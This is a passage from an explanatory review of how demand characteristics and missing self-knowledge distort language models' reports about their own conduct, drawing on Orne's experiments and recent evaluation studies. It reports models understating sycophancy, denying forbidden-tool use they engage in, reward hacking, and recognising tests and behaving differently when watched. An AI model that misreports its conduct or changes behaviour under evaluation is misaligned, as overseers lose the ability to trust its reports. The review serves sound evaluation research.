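# Controlling demand characteristics when questioning language models about their own conduct

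## Demand characteristics and what models are asked about themselves

Demand characteristics are the cues in a study from which a participant can infer its purpose or the answer the researcher expects. When those cues change what the participant says or does, the change is a demand effect. The term comes from Martin Orne, who was studying hypnosis at Harvard Medical School around 1960. If participants can work out what an experiment should show, they may behave accordingly, and the researcher will then attribute the effect of their guess to the treatment.

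Researchers now question language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much as psychologists question people. Some questions are about the model's own conduct. Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet in use, so asking it how it would behave is an easy way to get information about the rest. The answer is a self-report, meaning a model's statement about what it did, would do or tends to do.

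In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and the user then insisted that a different option was correct. They used 20 questions per subject and calculated a separate rate for each subject. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, answered zero for every subject, but it did give way when tested, more often in some subjects than in others.

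The model may have answered zero because it has no usable information about how often it gives way, or because something in the question made zero look like the right thing to say.

### Orne's adding task

Orne wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test this, he needed a task that people who were not hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how hard it was to find one. In one attempt, the experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits and told them to add neighbouring numbers, which took 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter then took the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. Subjects were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

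So Orne's group made the task worse. After each sheet, the subject had to take a card from a pile, and every card carried the same instruction: tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. People kept at this for several hours too, with little sign of hostility. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, they called it a test of endurance, or something of the kind.

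This evidence is thin. Orne called it highly informal, and each group had three or four subjects. It also shows obedience to explicit instructions rather than a demand effect, since nobody had hinted at a result for the subjects to produce. Orne's explanation of their patience links the two. He argued that people who take part in an experiment assume it serves a purpose and want it to succeed, so they look for clues to what success would be. He defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the experimenter's manner. The procedure itself is also a cue, because anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can see that the researcher expects a change.

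A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Studies of sensory deprivation had reported striking effects from isolating people, and Orne suspected that the alarming preliminaries did some of the work. He and Karl Scheibe therefore left the deprivation out. Subjects spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had all the trappings of a deprivation study, down to a red panic button; the other group heard that they were merely controls and had no button. On 13 of 14 measures the groups differed in the direction that the trappings would suggest, although only six of the differences passed even a lenient test of significance. (Later experiments that simply told people the hypothesis have found a small average effect with wide variation, according to *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*.)

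Demand effects don't require lying. Orne thought that people played the part of the good subject largely without being conscious of it. Corneille and Lush go further in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* and argue that cues can produce real experiences. They cite a study in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It contained none, yet about 30% said afterwards that they would testify at a murder trial to having tasted it. A demand effect in a model's self-report likewise need not involve deception.

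### Four ways to take part

Orne's good subject is cooperative and tries to confirm the hypothesis. Other psychologists disagreed about the motive. Milton Rosenberg described an apprehensive participant, who expects the psychologist to be judging them and answers so as to come out well. Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, thought people accept what the experimenter tells them and obey. He rejected Orne's picture of the participant as a sceptical detective. That dispute led to the idea of the faithful participant, who follows the instructions and sets aside any suspicions. A hostile participant, whom Corneille and Lush call reactant, works against the hypothesis, like the "survey trolls" who claim to believe conspiracy theories.

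Experiments have not settled whether people's desire to help the researcher is stronger than their desire to look good when the two conflict. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People Studying People*, describe one experiment in which people protected their image, a modified replication in which they followed the demand cues, and a third study in which they again protected their image. Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that each theorist was partly correct, which seems right.

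For a model, these roles are best taken as names for patterns of answers, not as claims about motives. Suppose the evaluator's wording hints that she expects the model to give way often. A cooperative pattern produces a high number. An apprehensive pattern produces a low one because giving way sounds like a fault, and a hostile pattern also produces a low one. A faithful pattern produces the number the model would have given without the hint, which may also be low. The evaluator therefore can't identify the pattern from the number alone. Identifying it is even harder if the model has misread the hint, because a cooperative participant who guesses the wrong hypothesis can give answers that count against the evaluator's actual one.

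### What has to happen for a demand effect

Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a chain of three conditions that must all hold for a cue to affect a participant's answer. The participant must receive the cue, be motivated to act on it, and be capable of acting on it.

One of Orne's hypnosis studies, which Rosnow and Rosenthal retell, illustrates that subjects must receive a cue to respond to it. Two sections of a psychology course watched a demonstration of hypnosis. In one section, the hypnotised volunteers displayed a rigid dominant hand, a symptom Orne had made up, and the class heard that this was standard. An experimenter later hypnotised nine students from that section, and five showed the symptom, while none of the volunteers from the other section did.

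A model receives a cue when the text it processes contains the cue and the cue registers in a way that could affect the output. That text includes the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction at the start. Training text can also supply cues. For example, a published paper about a benchmark can play the same role as the campus rumour in Orne's account. An evaluator can look for signs that the model received a cue by asking it afterwards what it thought the study was about. Psychologists call the careful version of this funnel debriefing.

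Motivation is the difficult condition to apply to models, since it seems to require that a model want something. In people, motivation does matter. Page (1969) studied experiments in which people come to like nonsense syllables paired with pleasant words, and argued that subjects who saw the purpose then chose whether to cooperate or resist, and that most cooperated. In *The good-subject effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) had a confederate tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis in advance. The participants tended to confirm it, but this tendency depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

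By comparing a model's answers with and without a cue that indicates the expected answer, an evaluator can test whether the cue makes that answer more likely. This doesn't require deciding whether the model wants anything. Training could easily produce such an effect, for instance if the people who rate a model's replies prefer agreeable ones. A cue may also make the expected answer less likely. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the expectation without being obvious, and that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

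Capability means that the model is able to give the expected answer. A cue that the evaluator hopes for a high mathematics score does not help a model solve a problem that is beyond it. Capability hardly limits self-reports, because writing "5" is as easy as writing "30". The only real limit is the end of the scale. If a model already answers zero, a cue to answer lower will have no visible effect.

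Controls for self-reports therefore have to target the cue or the tendency to follow it. The eight strategies that Rosnow and Rosenthal list for human studies divide the same way, and none makes compliance impossible. Six hide, weaken or replace the cues, for example through blind procedures or false hypotheses about the purpose of the study. The other two reduce the motive to comply, for example by guaranteeing anonymity.

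### Biases that look similar

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. If an evaluator makes plain that she expects a model to report giving in often, and the model reports that it never does, its answer shows this bias and no visible effect of her expectation. When the expected answer is also the flattering one, an evaluator cannot separate the effect of the bias from the effect of her expectation with a single question.

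Acquiescence is a tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. An acquiescent model agrees that it usually keeps a correct answer under pressure and, in a fresh conversation, agrees that it usually gives way. Blandfort and Pawar measured this tendency on 151 categories of question by comparing how often a model affirmed a behaviour when doing so required answering "yes" and when it required answering "no". The size of that gap depended largely on the model, whereas overall rates of agreement were similar across models.

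Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. For example, a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user objects that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. This can happen outside a study and without the model guessing a hypothesis. The evaluator's case is more complicated because she is asking about sycophancy itself. If she remarks that the model surely never gives in to users, a sycophantic model may agree with that too, and her cue then produces a demand effect through sycophancy.

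Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, as when a model writes in its reasoning that the user's objection looks scripted. This is different from knowing what the tester hopes to find. Recognising a test can also change a model's conduct without changing what it reports about itself. For example, a model may hold firm against an objection because it has recognised the test. Its claim to hold firm then matches the measurement but misdescribes what it does with ordinary users. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this.

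### Three kinds of question

An evaluator can ask a model about what it just did, as in "Did you change your answer because the user objected?" The exchange is still in the model's context, so the model can check whether its answer changed. The reason for the change is not written down anywhere, however, and the question sounds like an accusation.

She can instead show the model one exchange and ask what it would do in that case, or ask what it tends to do. The second question requires the model to estimate a rate over many cases, most of which it hasn't been shown.

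A model's ability to predict what it would do in a single case is poor evidence that it can report what it usually does. Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama 3.3 70B further training on 30,000 examples in which it had to predict some property of its own next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reports of its tendencies and its measured behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

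Questions about tendencies also differ in breadth. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses both general items on the Big Five personality traits and items about one policy in one task. For the task-specific items, the model rates matters such as its attitude and intention from 1 to 7. "Are you agreeable?" and "Would you keep a correct answer in a chemistry quiz if the user objected?" are both about tendencies, but only the second specifies a behaviour that an evaluator could count.

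### Two sources of error

Suppose the model gives way in 30 cases out of 100 and reports 5. To split the error one needs a third number: what the model would report if nothing in the question favoured one answer over another. Call it the neutral report. Then

reported rate − measured rate = (neutral report − measured rate) + (reported rate − neutral report).

The first bracket is the error from missing self-knowledge, and the second is the error from adjustment to the questioner. If the neutral report is 15, missing self-knowledge accounts for −15 of the total error of −25, and adjustment accounts for −10. A perfect control for demand characteristics would raise the report to 15, which is still only half the true value.

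A control can do no more than that, because it changes only the cues: the wording, the setting and the form of the answer. Changing these gives the model no information about how often it gives way, and can only help it report information that was already available to it. Showing the model a record of its past behaviour does supply information, but this corrects the model's ignorance and would help just as much if the questioner had no expectations. In some cases, the model may have no information about how often it gives way to report. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt represents what its next reply will be like, but that no single pass of computation represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

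The two errors can also cancel. If the neutral report were 45 and adjustment lowered it by 15, the model would report 30, which happens to be correct. Removing the demand effect would then make the report less accurate, so a change in accuracy does not by itself show whether a control has worked.

In practice an evaluator cannot obtain the neutral report, since Orne was surely right that no study is free of cues. She has to estimate it by varying the cues and checking whether the answer changes. The split is also a simplification. Blandfort and Pawar list eight points at which a self-prediction can go wrong, including an ambiguous question and a noisy measurement of the behaviour. They add that an invented answer, a sincere answer borrowed from general descriptions of AI assistants and a consistent misreport can all produce the same transcript. The consistent misreport is the hardest case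 for the evaluator. If training has left a model with a denial that persists however the question is worded, her controls will show no demand effect, and the model will appear not to know about its own conduct.

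## Whether a model's account of itself predicts its behaviour

When rewording a question changes a model's answer, an evaluator has to measure the model's behaviour to tell which answer is closer to the truth. A control for demand characteristics is worth using if it makes the model's reports better predictors of its measured behaviour.

An evaluator should score a model's self-report on both the overall rate it gives and how it ranks different situations. Suppose a model gives way to a user's objection on 10% of history questions, 30% of chemistry questions and 50% of law questions. If it reports 0%, 20% and 40%, every figure is ten points too low, but the order is right and the evaluator can see that law is the worst subject. If it reports 30% for all three, the average is right, but she can't tell which subject is worst. A demand effect that lowers every answer by the same amount makes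 only the overall rate wrong, while one that pushes every answer to zero also erases the order.

Scoring the order also helps with errors that cancel, since ignorance and adjustment are unlikely to offset each other in a way that ranks twenty academic subjects correctly.

### How to score a prediction

Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions this way on nine evaluations, including the sycophancy test with MMLU questions. In their reward-hacking test, the model takes an exam that shows how many points each option earns, and the option worth the most points is one the model believes is wrong. PropensityBench puts an agent (a model that acts through software tools) under increasing pressure and counts how often it uses a forbidden tool to finish its task. In two tests set at an airline's service desk, a customer demands something the airline's policy forbids. One counts how often the model breaks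 the policy, and the other counts how often it transfers the customer to a human. The remaining four cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, accuracy on MMLU, and severe misconduct such as blackmail.

They tested six small and mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning mode both off and on, for twelve entries in all.

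Each evaluation consists of conditions, such as the academic subjects in the sycophancy test, and each condition has a measured rate. Write yᵢ for the measured rate in condition i, ŷᵢ for the predicted rate, and C for the number of conditions. The main score is the Pearson correlation across conditions:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ(yᵢ − mean y)²]

It is 1 when the predictions rise exactly in line with the measured rates, around 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when the model predicts high rates where the measured rates are low. The signed bias, which is the average of ŷᵢ − yᵢ over the C conditions, shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. A negative bias means the model understates the rates on average.

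Llama 3.3 70B answered zero for every subject, which shows why one score is not enough. Every ŷᵢ equals the mean of the predictions, so the numerator and denominator of r are both zero, which leaves r undefined. Blandfort and Pawar enter it as 0 because a constant answer doesn't distinguish worse subjects from better ones. If the model seldom gave way, the same answer could still have a small signed bias and be nearly accurate, but it would be useless for deciding what to test.

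Even a perfect predictor would not reach r = 1, because the measured rates are themselves estimates. If a model really gives way 30% of the time, a sample of 20 questions will typically miss that figure by about ten percentage points. The noise ceiling is the best correlation that this measurement error allows. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar used the measured rates to simulate pairs of repeat experiments and calculated how strongly the two experiments in a pair correlate. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, because both simulated experiments contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. If repeat experiments would correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction that scores 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation for which repeats would correlate below 0.5.

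### What the models' answers predicted

These are the average correlations that Blandfort and Pawar obtained on test data they had held back:

| Where the prediction comes from | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, from its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same record | +0.28 |
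| The model, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Asking a model directly therefore reveals almost nothing about where a behaviour will be common. Using the exact test items helps, but the median score was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. An evaluator who assumes that the model behaves like other models does much better than one who asks it.

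The comparison with other models matters because a model can describe itself correctly without self-knowledge. Its training data may include a great deal about how AI assistants behave, and a general description of assistants will fit it if it is a typical one. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) states the standard that a model with privileged access to its own state should describe that state better than another model that sees the same outside information.

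The models did badly by that standard. Comparing them with the +0.35 figure is slightly unfair, since averaging many models' answers cancels some of the noise in each. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). When models read records of measured behaviour and predicted the missing conditions, they did no better with their own record (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25). Answers about AI assistants in general also predicted behaviour about as well as answers about the model itself.

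If a new wording raises the correlation between a model's account of itself and its behaviour from +0.04 to +0.20, the wording is useful, but the model may only be giving its opinion of AI assistants in general more freely. To show that the wording has brought out self-knowledge, the evaluator must also show that the improved answers fit this model's behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of competing models.

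If all models found the same subjects hard, even perfect self-knowledge would be indistinguishable from knowledge of models in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as 1 − (r_pool/c)², where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. For MMLU accuracy the share is about 0.04, so failure to find self-knowledge there is very weak evidence against it. For breaches of airline policy the share is about 0.97, which should make that test the most informative of the nine, except that it had only seven test conditions and the model had to predict a long conversation from its opening. The demographic-bias test has a large model-specific share and neither problem, and direct self-reports on it correlated with behaviour at −0.11.

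Answers based on the exact test items did improve prediction slightly beyond what the other models' behaviour already predicts (a partial correlation of +0.12), mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that skill at reading the items could produce this without any self-knowledge. Some models consistently rated themselves least sycophantic in the subject areas where they gave way most. These answers still carry information, because an evaluator who has measured sycophancy in a few subject areas could learn to reverse them.

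In the study, larger models were not detectably better at direct self-report. The estimated gain was +0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

### The direction of the error

The rates that models reported directly were on average 19 percentage points too low (a signed bias of −0.19). Showing models the exact test items roughly halved the bias, to −0.09.

The worst case was PropensityBench, at −0.42. Every model said it would never use the forbidden tool in any condition. Since the prediction was always zero, the models in that calculation must have used the tool about 42% of the time on average. Three of the twelve entries (both versions of GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on) are missing from the calculation because they never used the tool in the test conditions, so their denials were true. Because every model gave the same denial, it can't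 help anyone tell which models would use the tool.

Much of the bias is probably self-flattery, but some of it may be poor calibration. The models also underestimated their accuracy on MMLU by 8 points, an error that does not make them look better.

The bias also doesn't show how much the models know about their own behaviour. Their answers were stable, with a split-half reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so random noise doesn't explain the errors. Blandfort and Pawar lean towards ignorance, partly because the models showed little self-knowledge even when given the exact items or a deniable way to answer, but they concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. That reading seems right, and missing self-knowledge looks like a large part of the error on most of the nine evaluations.

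### Do models that call themselves cautious act cautiously?

Blandfort and Pawar's main score compares conditions within one model. Researchers can also compare models with each other, as personality psychologists do with people, to test whether models that describe themselves as more cautious behave more cautiously.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour using questions written for language models. Earlier studies had mostly used human questionnaires, so a poor match with behaviour might have meant only that human traits describe models badly. Contreras wrote 300 items on matters such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each to 25 models 30 times, in a fresh conversation every time. The answers fell into five factors: responsiveness, deference,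 guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model answer 20 ordinary user prompts five times. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three AI judges rated all of them.

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Unreliable raters can't explain such a low correlation. Even with the noise in their ratings, the maximum possible correlation was between .55 and .78, depending on the factor, and the humans agreed reasonably well with the AI judges (.51). The failure is most telling for guardedness, where human ratings were most reliable but self-reports correlated with them at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

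Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40, or 71% of its ceiling. With only 25 models, the interval around that figure includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (.12). If self-reported verbosity tracks anything, it is closer to how padded a model's answers seem than to how long they are.

On responsiveness, the factor closest to general helpfulness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. The difference is just significant in a single uncorrected test (p = .04) and needs replication. If it holds up, it matters a lot for work on controls, where AI judges are the cheap way to measure behaviour. The judge and the model being questioned may have learned the same picture of a good assistant in training. A control could then appear to make self-reports more accurate when it has only moved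 them closer to that picture. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting forbidden tool calls instead of rating "helpfulness".

The questionnaire looked excellent by the usual internal checks. Models answered consistently, and the same five factors appeared in both halves of the data. This consistency shows that a model describes itself in a stable way, but not that the description is accurate.

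Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried to match their questions as closely as possible to the behaviour they measured. They rewrote statements from established human questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." From each statement they generated realistic requests for advice in which one course of action fits the statement and the other contradicts it, and three people checked every scenario. They compared self-reports with behaviour only on scenarios that divided human annotators, because in the others the situation may determine the answer regardless of the model's leanings.

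All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most then recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the midpoint of a seven-point rating scale has no fixed relation to a rate of 50%, and how often impulsive advice appears depends on which dilemmas the researchers wrote. Comparing models with each other doesn't require a common scale, so the stronger finding is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, or more empathetic, than others.

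### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some self-reports predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which entity they preferred in every pair from a list of 72, and turned the choices into a ranking. In separate queries, a user asked the models which of two entities to donate to. The preference and donation rankings correlated at .94 to .98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved entities they ranked low (.57 to .83).

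These numbers are far from +0.04, but the two tasks are similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" both call for a verbal choice between the same two names, so the same associations can drive both answers. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the donation decision was subjective, to reduce refusals, and acknowledge that this cue may have signalled that the models could use their own preferences. The study does not include a comparison with other models' preferences, so it remains open whether the rankings reflect anything specific to the particular model.

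The link was much weaker for behaviour other than giving advice. The models answered reading-comprehension questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a given entity. Two of the five did slightly better for entities they preferred, with a difference of less than one percentage point between the top and bottom of the ranking. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable difference. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, although they had too few trials to detect a small one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked for good essays, translations and other writing, and in return offered models outcomes they had said they valued. They conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere.

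*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* falls between these results. When the questionnaire used task-specific items and shared a conversation with the task, self-reports correlated with behaviour at +0.40 across three tasks, which is comparable to people. General personality items did not predict behaviour. When the task took place in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07, so the higher figure seems to reflect the questionnaire's influence on the behaviour. For honesty, measured by how models adjust their stated confidence, the correlation fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that an ordinary, untrained self-report can predict conduct beyond the conversation it came from. However, only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation when all the tasks were taken together.

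The same study found one strong relationship between self-report and behaviour, but it was the reverse of what the reports implied. Models that reported a firmer intention to sort words without bias later gave more stereotyped associations (−0.59 in one conversation, −0.66 in separate ones).

### What models can learn about themselves

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this and similar results as showing that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of their own processing.

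A model's ability to predict its own behaviour can be very narrow. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary labels. The model learned to give the right label when asked what its first or second word would be, even though that question had not appeared in training. This only requires the model to produce the word that the prompt already triggers and give it as an answer about itself.

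*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that is harder for a sceptic to explain. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights on the attributes of the options, then asked them in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the true weights at .54 and .50. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from a general theory of AI assistants, and untrained models guessed no better than chance. The models were accurately reporting a tendency rather than describing a single reply. One explanation is that training stored a fact about the model's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, so the model looks up the answer without observing its own decisions. An evaluator who only wants to predict behaviour does not need to know whether this explanation is correct.

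Other tests have found no advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

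These findings are compatible with the null results if models can acquire self-knowledge but seldom get it from ordinary training. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by training four models on their own measured rates. Each example showed the model a few questions of one kind and gave the number of times in 100 that it would answer yes. On categories outside the training data, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predicted and measured acquiescence rose from −0.17 to about +0.7. But the improvement did not spread consistently to the other evaluations, and the training changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe. A newly trained model may therefore accurately describe how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now, and the evaluator has to measure its behaviour again to find out.

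## How a model infers the purpose of a question, and how that changes its answer

Much of the error in models' descriptions of themselves probably comes from ignorance, but ignorance does not explain why a model describes itself more favourably once it can tell what kind of test it is taking. For a cue to have that effect, the model has to infer the question's purpose from it, and that inference has to change the answer. Researchers can test these steps separately, the first by asking the model to guess the purpose and the second by stating the purpose outright. If they only add a cue and see the answer change, they can't be sure that the model inferred anything, since a word like "cheating" might change the answer through its associations alone.

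### What gives the purpose away

Evaluators have the most control over the wording of a question, but they can't easily keep it from biasing the answer. In the reward-hacking test that Blandfort and Pawar used, for example, an evaluator who wants the model to predict how often it would choose a wrong answer for points has to describe the situation. The model may misunderstand a vague description of what she is counting, but an exact one reveals that she is counting something most people would call cheating. Blandfort and Pawar found that explaining the measurement more fully made the models' denials stronger. Graded estimates of reward hacking fell to zero once the question named the behaviour, even though the extra information should have helped the models predict it.

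Several similar questions together reveal more about their purpose than any one of them does alone. "I make friends easily" could appear in many contexts, but a reader who sees it next to "I often feel blue" and "I pay attention to details" will recognise a personality test.

A model can infer the purpose of a question from earlier turns of the conversation, even when the purpose isn't clear from the question itself. If a user discusses research on sycophancy with a chatbot and then asks whether it ever gives in to users, the earlier discussion indicates roughly what the question is about. Researchers can easily overlook this cue because the question looks neutral on its own.

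Artificial details matter most when the model works as an agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists such details as inconsistent responses from software tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Tests that start from real conversations can have the same problem. OpenAI takes real sessions, strips out identifying details and lets a new model continue from a chosen point, while another language model simulates the tools. If the simulated tools give contradictory responses, the new model can notice that the setting is artificial. OpenAI adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so an evaluator can't check an environment once and then rely on it for years.

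Making a scenario more realistic may also be the wrong way to keep a model from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that awareness of the test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Removing metacognitive instructions, which tell the model to reflect on its own thinking, from the system prompt eliminated the awareness even in capable models. An evaluator who asks a model to consider its goals carefully before it answers may therefore be giving it a cue that it is being tested.

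Models also learn about published tests from their training data. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which nine models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and judged whether each came from a test. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It named particular benchmarks, including MMLU, when explaining its judgements. Other explanations mentioned formatting and synthetic web pages. Some models also treated the researchers' question as a clue, reasoning that people are only asked about tests when they are being tested.

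The models in that study could often identify the purpose of a test as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 93% of the time when the prompt stated that the transcript came from an evaluation, and 84% of the time without that statement. With open-ended questions and no framing, it succeeded nearly half the time. These models are old, and newer ones are probably better at this. On the other hand, all nine models overestimated how many transcripts were tests, and a model reading a transcript to classify it is looking for clues it might otherwise miss.

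Knowing about a benchmark may make a model's self-report more accurate instead of distorting it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that their nine evaluations are public, which should have made it easier for models to predict their own results. A model that has read about a sycophancy test may know both that giving in to users is a fault and that models like it often do.

A model can also register a cue without using it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The probes classified current safety evaluations correctly, which suggests that models already represent these tests as artificial. However, information that a probe can read may not influence the model's answer, so testing whether a cue changes the answer requires separate experiments.

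### More items, better scores

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) controlled how much a model could infer by changing how many items it saw at once. They gave models a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. The five-point answer scale stayed the same, and so did the instructions, except for the number of answers requested.

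As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores rose on the four traits that people generally like (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness) and fell on neuroticism. When the batch size increased from one item to 20, conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations in the human population, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

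Salecha and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the questionnaire. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its scores then moved in the desirable direction even when it was given only one item, and by roughly as much as when it was given five items without being told. A model answering 20 items in a row might drift towards high scores by staying consistent with its earlier answers, but that can't explain a shift on a single item, where there are no earlier answers to match.

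Models that are about equally good at inferring a question's purpose evidently differ in how much they act on it. When Salecha and colleagues compared asking one survey item at a time with asking ten, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. The answers of the two versions of Claude 3 shifted by only 0.29 and 0.62, although Claude 3 recognised the survey about as reliably.

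Neither paraphrasing the items nor changing their order made much difference to the shift. Reverse-coding, which means rewriting an item with a negation so that agreement indicates less of the trait, reduced it more. With every item reversed, GPT-4's shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38. Acquiescence, a growing tendency to agree with statements, can't be the whole explanation. If it were, reversing the items would have reversed the shift.

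The single-item scores are less flattering, but not necessarily more accurate, since Salecha and colleagues compared answers only with other answers. GPT-4's single-item average for extraversion was 3.00, the midpoint of the scale. A model that cannot infer the purpose of an isolated statement may choose the middle. If so, part of the shift is from giving no real answer to giving a flattering one.

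The same doubt applies to a later study of health questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini on standard scales for depression, anxiety, drinking and general lifestyle. Each model completed 100 "naive" trials, in which it saw one item alone, and 100 "informed" trials, in which it saw the full questionnaire. Despite the label, O'Malley did not disclose the hypothesis in the informed trials.

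Models consistently gave healthier answers when they saw the full questionnaire. Average scores on the depression and anxiety scales fell by up to 11.9 points, or 1.3 human standard deviations. The smaller models shifted more on mental health and the larger reasoning models shifted more on lifestyle, so the effect did not simply increase with model size.

A score that falls by 11.9 points must start at 11.9 or higher, which a doctor would read as at least moderate symptoms on either scale. Language models don't sleep badly or drink, so there is no behaviour to check these answers against, and it would be odd to conclude that the model is depressed and hides it when it recognises the questionnaire. O'Malley's results are good evidence that context changes answers, but no evidence that an item asked on its own produces a neutral report.

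### One sentence about how a score will be used

Adding items to a prompt changes several things at once, whereas Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, changed a single sentence. Their design shows unusually clearly how a stated purpose can affect a model's answers. The models scored texts rather than describing themselves, however, so the results are not about self-report.

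In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and gave each company a sentiment score between −1 and 1. In one condition, the model was also told, in an extra sentence of the prompt, that the score would later help to predict the company's stock return for the month. If the score reflects only the transcript's information about the business, that sentence should not change it.

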